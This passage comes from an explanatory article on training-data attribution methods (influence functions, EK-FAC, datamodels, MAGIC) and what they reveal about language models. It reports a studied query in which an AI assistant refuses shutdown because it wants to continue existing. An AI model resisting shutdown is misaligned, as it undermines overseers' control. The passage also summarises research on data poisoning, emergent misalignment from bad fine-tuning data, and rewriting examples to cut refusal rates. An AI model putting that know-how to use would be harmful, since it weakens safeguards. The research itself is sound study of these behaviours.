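They also used it to find a fault in a sample. They trained another logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to the hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 4, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, each of the 4 training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed the problem as easily, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature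 for being a child.

### The same derivatives measure sampling error

Survey statisticians use influence functions to estimate how much a result would vary from one sample to another. Let Dᵢ be the rate at which an estimate changes as weight shifts toward observation *i*. For the mean, Dᵢ is the observation minus the mean, so the five numbers give −8, −6, −4, −2 and 20. The *infinitesimal jackknife* estimates the sampling variance as

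(1/n²) Σ Dᵢ²

which is 520/25 = 20.8, for a standard error of 4.6. The textbook formula for the variance of a mean gives 26, for a standard error of 5.1. The two variances differ by the same factor of (n − 1)/n as before.

*Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021) explains why squared influences can be used to estimate variance. A sample's result differs from the population's by roughly the average influence of the sample's members, and the variances of independent contributions add. This requires a smooth estimator, one that responds almost linearly to small changes in the weights. The derivatives in the sample must also be close to those in the population.

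The method extends to complicated surveys. *On the estimation of complex statistics combining different surveys* (2024) uses a version that Deville developed in 1999 for any sampling design. *Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning* (2026) applies the method to estimates that rely on machine learning. It adds up the weighted influences of people who were sampled together, such as those in one district, and calculates the variance from these totals.

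The individual influences also contain information that a standard error leaves out. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) reanalyzes an experiment that offered small loans to some of about 16,500 Mexican households. The loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. One household had an influence of 4.95, so removing it should have changed the estimate to +$0.40, and repeating the analysis without that household gave the same figure. Removing 15 households gave a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

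If σ is the square root of the average of Dᵢ², the standard error is σ/√n. In the linear approximation, removing the most influential share α of the observations can change the estimate by up to σ√(α(1 − α)). This limit doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 observations, removing the most influential 1 percent could change the estimate by up to about ten standard errors. Meng's identity implies something similar for polls in which people choose whether to reply.

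### What deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that removing an example moves that point only slightly. A deep network usually has many parameter settings with equally low loss, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have flat directions, where the formula divides by zero, or directions in which the loss curves downward. The Hessian is also very large, and would have 2.7 trillion entries for the classifier with 1,649,402 parameters that memorized random labels.

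Researchers therefore usually replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation of H that never has negative curvature under the usual losses. The *damping* term λI adds a small amount of curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse of G + λI multiplies a gradient by 0.99 in a direction where the curvature of G is 1, and by 100 in a flat direction. Software can approximate the product of this inverse and a gradient without writing out the matrix.

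Koh and Liang tried damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But in 2020 Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found that influence estimates for deep networks were "fragile" and often disagreed with the results of retraining. Their accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, how the inverse was approximated and the test example.

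In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a different quantity than the effect of retraining. They divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a change from the trained ones. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Third, if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of further training on all the other examples. The last two parts are the error of the straight-line approximation and the error in computing the inverse. The first three parts caused most of the mismatch in every task they tested, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model.

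They then wrote down the question that the damped formula does answer. If θˢ are the finished parameters, it approximates the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ Dist(predictions of θ, predictions of θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where the sum covers the training examples and Dist is a measure of distance based on the loss, called the Bregman divergence. The first term keeps the network's predictions as they are, the second makes the network worse at example *z*, and the third keeps the parameters nearby. Bae and colleagues call the solution the *proximal Bregman response function*. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three other ways of calculating the effect of removing a handwritten digit.

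| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation is imprecise because the researchers removed only 20 digits, one at a time, but the last column is clearly different from the other two. Koh and Liang retrained their small network from its finished parameters and looked only at the 100 most influential examples, whose effects are easiest to detect. Based on the table, these choices may explain why their result was better than those of Basu and colleagues.

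Bae and colleagues show that influence estimates limited to small changes in the trained network are still useful for finding mislabeled examples. They are less useful for explaining why a network learned one rule instead of another. If some photographs early in training led a network to rely on sand, such an estimate may miss their effect because it doesn't account for what the network would have learned without them.

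### Four families of methods

Gradient similarity takes the least computation of the gradient-based methods, requiring one gradient per training example. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves ∇φ · ∇L, so an example scores highly if a training step on it would move the parameters in a direction that changes the behavior. However, it ignores how much that move would raise the loss on other examples. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian in a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, even though many of them made it worse at this. Methods such as TRAK and TrackStar compress the gradients to save memory and add a rough correction for curvature.

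EK-FAC approximates the curvature more closely. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. The basic version, K-FAC, approximates each entry by multiplying a number from one table by a number from another, and each table has only a million entries. One table records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The inverse of the approximate Hessian can then be computed from the inverses of the two tables. Fitting the tables takes one pass over the training data, and EK-FAC makes a second pass to correct the scale. Sindlinger and colleagues omitted this correction because it did not clearly improve their results. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models.

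EK-FAC is still slow. In *Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), it took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. A much simpler method, which took 57 seconds, compares the network's internal response to each example with a direction that represents a trait such as flattery.

*Datamodels*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian by retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the behavior of each, and fit the equation

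φ(subset) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ

where the sum covers the examples in the subset and wᵢ is the estimated contribution of example *i*. This resembles Feldman and Zhang's experiment with thousands of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks. It relies on real retraining but assumes that contributions add up.

When there are fewer retrained models than training examples, many different estimates of the examples' contributions fit the results equally well. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) resolves this by assuming that only a few examples matter for any one answer. If *k* out of *n* examples matter, the number of subsets needed is on the order of k ln(n/k), or about 617 for 50 examples out of 11.4 million. The method also avoids retraining a model on each subset. It instead learns small adjustments to a finished model's internal activations that imitate the effect of that training, so the accuracy of the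 results is limited by how well the adjustments imitate it.

The method that follows training most closely is MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe in *MAGIC*. It works backward through every training step. Let aₜ be the rate at which the final behavior changes with the parameters at step *t*. At the end of training, this is just the gradient of φ. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the software works back one step at a time using

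aₜ = aₜ₊₁ − ηHₜaₜ₊₁

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Whenever example *i* was in the batch, it moved the parameters by −η∇L(zᵢ, θₜ). Removing the example would undo these moves, so the predicted effect is

Σ η aₜ₊₁ · ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)

summed over the steps that used the example. The method never inverts a Hessian, and it doesn't matter whether training reached a minimum.

MAGIC requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, though researchers can often modify them to be. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

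| Method | How it accounts for the other examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | It doesn't | One gradient per training example |
| EK-FAC | Approximate curvature at the end of training | The same gradients, plus one or two passes to fit the curvature |
| Datamodels | Retraining on random subsets | Many training runs, which can serve for any number of behaviors |
| MAGIC | Derivatives through every training step | Three to five times the cost of training, for each behavior |

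For a single test picture and a small CIFAR-10 network, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. For many test pictures, MAGIC is slower than the other two because it needs a separate backward run for each picture. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by tracing well-chosen combinations of behaviors and estimating the individual ones from the results. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, their method was more accurate than the alternatives for the same number of backward runs.

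### Scoring the methods against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, such as 1 percent, retrain the model, and measure the behavior. They repeat this for many random parts. The attribution method predicts each result by adding up the influences of the removed examples. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and results, so it is 1 if the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order and about 0 if its predictions are random. With four retrained models, swapping two neighbors in the order lowers the score to 0.8.

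The score depends only on order, so a method that makes every effect ten times too large can still get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also show that, when effects roughly add up, the score is close to the ordinary correlation between the estimated and true influences of individual examples. In that case, a high score indicates that the estimates track individual influences as well as their totals.

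Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the data removed, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods they tested. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC because all the retrained models shared the same random seed, and MAGIC traces that particular run, whereas the other methods are designed to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the true losses, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

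Another test removes the examples that a method ranks highest and retrains the model without them. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, did this for four passages written by a small language model. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training texts for each passage and measured how much less likely the passage became after retraining. They also used a check that needs less compute, in which they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked texts and measured how much the passage's probability changed. A text can score well on this check just because it resembles the passage, even if the model never needed that text to write it. In their Wikipedia experiment, the best text found by simple word matching changed the probability more than the best text found by their own method.

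Large models are too expensive to retrain for such tests, but a weaker check is whether different methods agree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training examples. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and the level of agreement depended on the task. A list of "most influential" examples therefore partly reflects the choice of method.

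### Random variation between runs

Even exact retraining doesn't clearly show an example's effect if results vary from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to randomness in training. Suppose that removing one photograph lowers the probability of "camel" by 0.1 percentage points on average, while changing the random seed alone makes that probability vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run with the photograph and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Estimating the average difference with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 3,200 pairs of runs.

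Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction φ̂ as

(φ̂ − average φ)² + variance of φ between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second term, because that variation comes from the starting parameters and the order of the examples, not from the data. One proposal is to fix both, which makes the term zero. The question is then what this particular model would have done without the example, which is the right question for someone investigating a model already in use. But copies of a network that differ only in their seed can behave very differently on unusual inputs, so an influence found in one run may not exist in the next. To draw conclusions about a dataset in general, researchers would have to average over several seeds.

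### Effects that belong to a group

All these methods except gradient similarity try to account for the other examples, but they still give each example a single score. Even for a mean, the effects of removing examples separately don't always add up to the effect of removing them together. For example, five numbers that include an 8 and a 30 might have a mean of 10. Removing the 8 raises the mean from 10 to 10.5 if the 30 is present, but lowers it from 5 to 4 if the 30 is already gone. The separate effects of removing the 8 and the 30 from the full set add up to −4.5, but removing both changes the mean by −6.

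For a network, the difference can be much larger. If the training set contains two nearly identical images of camels in snow, removing either one may change nothing, because the network can still learn the same thing from the other. Each then has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, although removing both could make the network misclassify every camel in snow. The same may be true of the roughly 250 documents that implanted a behavior in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

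*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term to the formula to account for interactions within a group of training examples. In linear models, this brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became much less accurate as they removed more examples. MAGIC computes exact derivatives, but its predictions also became less accurate as the share of removed data rose from 1 to 20 percent, because a derivative describes only small changes to the training set.

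## What have attribution studies found in trained models?

In a poll, the estimate for farmers comes from the farmers' answers, which anyone can find using the occupation column. Training text has no column showing which documents a language model learned from when it learned to subtract or to decline a question. Documents on the same subject are the obvious candidates, and since 2023 researchers have been able to check that guess by ranking training text by its estimated influence on particular answers.

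### How concentrated is influence?

The first study of this kind on large language models was *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues examined four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query paired a prompt with a completion. They estimated each training passage's influence, which is how much one extra copy of the passage would raise the log probability of the completion. An influence of 1 multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 raises it by about 11 percent.

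In the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and no passage had an influence above 1 on any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. Most completions contain far more information than that, so they concluded that many passages had contributed to each one. The contributions were still very unequal. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query.

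Famous quotations were the exception. When the model completed one, such as the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 passages all contained nearly the same words. The researchers found no clear case of such copying in an AI assistant's ordinary answers.

Among the most influential passages, influence roughly followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For three of the eight queries, the fitted curve had an infinite standard deviation. This makes influence hard to study by sampling, because the usual margin of error assumes a finite standard deviation. A random sample of the training text can easily miss the most influential passages, and the spread of influences within the sample may not show that they are missing.

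Searching all the training text would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues searched a sample of at least 10 million passages for most experiments. Preselecting passages that share words with the query would have taken less computation, but it would have favored the kind of match they wanted to test for.

### Larger models and more abstract matches

In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer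 pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

A math problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. One of the most influential passages for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that held up an elevator, while the most influential passages for the largest model contained other worked calculations. The researchers also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages most influential for the English versions had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

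Which documents influence an answer therefore depends on the model as well as the text. In a small model, a document may only need to share a word with the answer, while a larger model can draw on documents that share a theme with it. However, the assistant's answers came from a model larger than all four, and the study covered only the first stage of training, before developers fine-tune a model to act as an assistant. The rankings therefore show which text made such an answer more likely at that stage, but they don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

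Even the largest model was sensitive to word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers reversed that order, the influence fell almost to zero. Counting sentences that mention both the office and the name, in either order, can therefore include many that do little to help a model complete this one.

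Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retraining. The proximal Bregman response describes small changes to a finished network, and they expected the method to miss larger reorganizations that happen during training.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare two kinds of question. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking all of that data for a single question would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so they sampled 5 million documents from across the training run.

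The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving simple equations. The researchers then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained its answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
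|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the top documents mostly showed how to do the kind of calculation the question required. In the slope task, the top 100 documents included the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), as mathematics or code, for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. The online forum network StackExchange supplied about ten times as many top documents as expected from its share of the training data.

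Ruis and colleagues also correlated the influence of all 5 million documents on one question with their influence on another. The influence scores tended to be correlated for two slope questions with different numbers, but not for most pairs of factual questions. The correlation mostly disappeared when they repeated the test with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation between reasoning questions, though, came from the way the answers laid out their steps.

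The models may instead have looked up their answers in documents so rare that the sample missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain some answers that were not influential. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found at least one of the steps in documents outside the top 500. This argument is good for arithmetic but weaker for slopes and equations, where they found only three such steps in total, because an answer missing from the sample cannot rank highly in it. The formulas near the top are better evidence for those tasks.

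They did not retrain either model without the influential documents. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, removing influential examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which supports the method but not this result.

If Ruis and colleagues are right, a training set does not need to cover every sum a user might ask for, because a document that shows the procedure can help even if it uses other numbers. For facts such as the year a library opened, the particular document matters much more, and whether a sample of the training text includes it is largely luck.

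### Removing the evidence and retraining

Neither study could confirm that the top passages had the property that mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore removed a known property from the training text. They first trained small language models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained a second set without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If the second model had not learned the pattern or fact, the first must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should identify those sentences.

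The grammar test used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the models trained on 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences from the training data lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. With 5.6 billion tokens, for example, accuracy fell from 86 to 54 percent for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation.

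Accuracy stayed well above chance for sentences such as "There are few cars". The models learned this pattern very easily, and the researchers also suspect that their filter missed some examples of it. The result for questions such as "Which girls ran?" is harder to interpret at 1.3 billion tokens, because even the model trained on the full text scored only 39 percent.

Facts were much harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", using only those whose two names appeared in the same sentence at least ten times in the training text. A model had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings. The researchers removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed sentences that contained only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for models trained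 on a general collection of text, and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for those trained on Wikipedia.

More individual answers changed than the small drop suggests. The Wikipedia model trained without the sentences failed on 261 facts, roughly 40 percent of those the full model had learned. Since it scored only 3.2 points lower, it must have got about 160 other facts right that the full model had missed. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. A model trained on few mentions of "Warsaw" is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, which can leave "Prague" as its top answer.

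They then limited the test to patterns and facts that only the full model had learned, and used three attribution methods to rank 5 million training sentences. For facts, the ranking also included the removed sentences. The table gives the best result among the three methods for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | Top ten sentences that contained the pattern |
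|---|---|---|
| There are few cars | There are all cars | up to 86% |
| Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | up to 30% |

Many of the other top sentences were also relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" connects a boy with a masculine pronoun, even though it does not contain "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by William Dai and others suggesting that such indirect evidence has an effect. In that study, removing the most influential sentences that a grammar filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences.

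For facts, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences from the general collection named both entities, and at most 26 percent of those from Wikipedia did. In a closer examination of the Wikipedia results from one method, K-FAC, 66 percent of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19 percent named both. Some named neither but included a phrase such as "capital of".

Treating the 66 percent as the method's error rate would be too harsh, because some of the sentences with a single name belonged to the removed text and may have helped the full model learn the fact. Frequent mentions of Paris can also make "Paris" a good guess for any question about a capital. However, 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a step in their calculation that gives very short texts too much weight. The experiment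 cannot fully separate useful indirect evidence from such mistakes. It also used one random seed per model and models far smaller than current ones.

### Which property of an example mattered?

Suppose an attribution method finds that a training photograph strongly influenced a classifier's answer "camel". The photograph shows a hump and a stretch of sand. It gets a single score, which does not show whether the classifier learned from the hump or the sand. People who inspect the top-ranked photographs tend to notice what they expect to find, but a classifier that uses the ground and one that uses the animal's body could have the same photographs at the top.

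One way to narrow this down is to compare two queries that differ only in the property of interest. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's influence on the unacceptable sentence from its influence on the acceptable one:

contrast = influence on "The boy hurt himself" − influence on "The boy hurt herself"

A training sentence that matters only because it contains "hurt" affects both terms about equally, so its effects cancel out. The contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words such as "anymore". For the other two patterns and for facts, the acceptable sentence alone gave a fairly similar ranking. A researcher could apply the same kind of contrast to the camel by comparing the original photograph with a copy in which grass replaces the sand.

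To use the contrast, someone must name the property beforehand, and a simpler tool may then work as well. For reflexive pronouns, the top ten sentences ranked by BM25, a standard method that scores texts by the words they share with a query, all contained the pattern. Matching words was enough because the two queries differ only in "himself" and "herself". BM25 did worse than the best attribution method on two of the other patterns and on facts.

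In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a network on the same pictures, looking for properties that nobody had named in advance. For each test picture, they used datamodels to estimate how much every training picture contributed under each method. They scaled the two resulting lists of numbers to length 1 and removed from the first the part it shared with the second.

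With two training pictures, for instance, the contributions might be (0.6, 0.8) under one method and (1, 0) under the other. Subtracting the shared part, (0.6, 0), leaves a remainder of (0, 0.8), so the first method relies on the second training picture in a way the other does not. Shah and colleagues searched such remainders for patterns that recurred across many test pictures, then looked at the pictures where each pattern was strongest. A person then guessed what those pictures had in common, and the researchers tested the guess by adding the suspected feature to other pictures.

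One study compared networks that differed only in whether their training included random crops and mirror images of the pictures, a common way to improve accuracy. These additions raised average accuracy from 81 to 89 percent. One group of test pictures showed spiders on webs. Adding a web to random pictures raised confidence in "spider" by an average of 15 percent in networks trained with crops and mirror images, but by only 1 percent in the others. The more accurate networks therefore relied more on the web.

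Another comparison used Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Pretraining on ImageNet weakened one shortcut and strengthened another. A yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 percent in networks trained from scratch but lowered it by 4 percent in pretrained networks. A human face in the background lowered that confidence by 1 percent in networks trained from scratch but raised it by 4 percent in pretrained networks.

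Someone still has to guess which feature a group of pictures shares, so a feature that nobody recognizes will go untested. But altering the pictures tests that guess directly, which a ranking alone cannot do.

### Influence on an internal direction

Kowal and colleagues changed the behavior being traced. An ordinary influence function starts from the probability of one particular answer. If the answer recommends revenge and also happens to mention identity checks and free-speech laws, the ranking may consist of documents about law. Their alternative, *concept influence*, starts from the network's internal activity. For an input *x*, let a(x) be the list of numbers that one layer produces, and let v be a direction in that layer associated with a trait such as malice. The method traces the quantity

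v · a(x)

which is high when the trait is active, whatever words the answer uses.

The revenge example comes from their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. To summarize which training examples mattered, they grouped the examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. Concept influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and most of those groups' influence came from examples the researchers knew to be harmful.

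To test the rankings, they fine-tuned the model on four datasets, each with half good examples and half bad. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one dataset, dangerous medical advice in another, insecure code in the third and faulty arithmetic in the fourth. All four kinds can cause emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples, removed some from either end of the ranking and retrained. Another language model scored how malicious the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

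Removing the most influential examples substantially lowered the model's maliciousness score in every setting. Training on only the most influential 10 to 20 percent of examples sometimes made the model more malicious than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on a selected part of it. Some bad examples raised the score more than others.

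Concept influence generally separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions. The simplest alternative, which only measures how strongly an example activates the direction, worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where nothing in the text looks malicious. In that case, an example's effect on training matters more than its content.

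The researchers also used OASST1, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Training on all of its English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from training on the 5 percent of examples that the simplest method ranked as safest, which again gave an instruction-following score of 67, with a malice score of 0.8. The differences in malice are small on a scale of 100, so the experiments with deliberately bad data are stronger evidence that the rankings work.

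### Rewriting instead of deleting

Filtering worked in those experiments partly because half of each dataset taught the same bad behavior. In ordinary fine-tuning data, deleting influential examples often has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such examples are unimportant or deletion is the wrong way to use them.

One attribution study examined whether a model declines questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. For four open models with one to seven billion parameters, the researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behavior. They then changed 2.5 percent of the examples, chosen from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, or at random. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the response to each question with one that encouraged or discouraged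 declining.

Deleting and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses consistently moved the models in the intended direction, and usually moved them further when the examples were chosen by the ranking than when they were chosen at random. The same contrast appeared when the researchers traced refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. The unmodified model scored 84.1 percent.

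| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples predicted to increase refusal most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Doubling the weight of examples ranked as strengthening refusal lowered the score slightly, although it was predicted to raise it. Rewriting those examples to discourage refusal cut the score in half. Much of that drop came from the new responses themselves, since rewriting random examples lowered the score by 21 points. Choosing examples by rank lowered it by another 21.5 points. On another test of harmful requests, the choice of examples made almost no difference. Encouraging refusal also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

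Rewriting a training example can have a much larger effect than deleting it, because rewriting removes the original response's influence and adds a new one. Suppose the original response pushes the model toward declining by 1 unit, and a rewritten response would push it 10 units the other way. Deleting the example would change the total by 1 unit, while rewriting it would change the total by 11. An influence function estimates the effect of deletion, and Luo and colleagues point out that it does not predict the effect of rewriting.

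It is less clear why the ranking helps with rewriting. The influential examples often involved unanswerable questions, including some that the original response had answered confidently. Luo and colleagues compared them with the examples that most strongly activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting those examples to discourage declining to answer worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them to encourage declining had much less effect, probably because many of their responses already declined. An example can therefore be relevant to a behavior even when changing it has little effect on that behavior.

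### When the methods disagree

All of these findings depend on the method that produced the ranking. Schoenegger and Roth, who found little agreement between methods that use different kinds of information, also tried an easier test than matching whole rankings. They used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only between those that match words and those that use a separate language model to compare texts.

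Kowal and colleagues found a similar disagreement between ordinary influence functions and concept influence. The two methods use the same approximation of curvature, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 in three of the four datasets. This does not show which method is wrong, if either is, because they may correctly measure different things. Finding out how removing or changing data affects the model still requires retraining it.

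For all of these methods, subject matter is a poor guide to which examples they group together. Schoenegger and Roth inspected 60 comparisons by hand and found that word matching often picked up repeated instructions. Methods that use gradients or the network's internal activity sometimes grouped examples that shared no topic. For instance, they placed refusals of dangerous requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. In both cases, the right response is to explain a limit instead of solving a task.

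Survey researchers can divide a population into groups before they collect answers, because they know which people an estimate for farmers is about. A developer can sort training text by topic, but the topics may not match how a model uses the documents. Sorting by topic would separate the refusals from the date statements, and would file a JavaScript function for drawing lines under programming instead of arithmetic. Counting the documents in each group would not solve the problem, because models can use the same documents differently. Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents showing how to calculate a slope, all in the training data of both models. Eighteen ranked among the top 100 for at least one slope question in the smaller model, but only eight did in the larger one.

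## Can reweighting or adding data make a network learn the intended rule?

Pollsters seldom throw away a lopsided sample, because they can often correct it by weighting the replies. If farmers make up 4 percent of a population but only 2 percent of the people who replied, a pollster can give each farmer a weight of 4/2 = 2 and everyone else a weight of 96/98, or 0.98, so that the weighted sample has the right share of farmers. Sarig and colleagues point out that these weights depend on who replied and not on the answers, so one set works for every question in the survey. They add that weighting probably cannot make a sample of people from the United States represent Canada, however much background information the pollster has.

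Developers use the same remedy under the name *importance weighting*. They minimize

(1/n) Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example *i*, and wᵢ is how common such an example is in the target population divided by how common it is in the training set. Suppose 10,000 photographs show 4,750 cows on grass, 4,750 camels on sand, 250 cows on sand and 250 camels on grass. To make the four groups count equally, the developers give each of the 500 mismatched photographs 19 times the weight of the others. A classifier that looks only at the ground then gets half of the total weight wrong, so it does no better than guessing.

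### Why the weights can stop mattering

Weighting works well for a model that is too simple to fit every example, because such a model must make some mistakes and the weights make some of them add more to the loss than others. A large network can fit every example by sorting most photographs by the ground and memorizing the 500 exceptions. Its loss is then close to zero on every training photograph. Multiplying that loss by 19 still leaves it close to zero, so the same network also minimizes the weighted loss, whatever the weights are.

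The usual loss, −ln p, never quite reaches zero, so the weights do affect training for a while. Take one cow and one camel that lie one unit apart on a line, and a model that gives each point on the line a score, positive for "camel" and negative for "cow". If the camel's score is M and the cow's is −M′, and both are large, the losses are about e^(−M) and e^(−M′). With a weight of w on the camel, the two examples pull equally hard on the boundary between the classes when

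w e^(−M) = e^(−M′), so M − M′ = ln w

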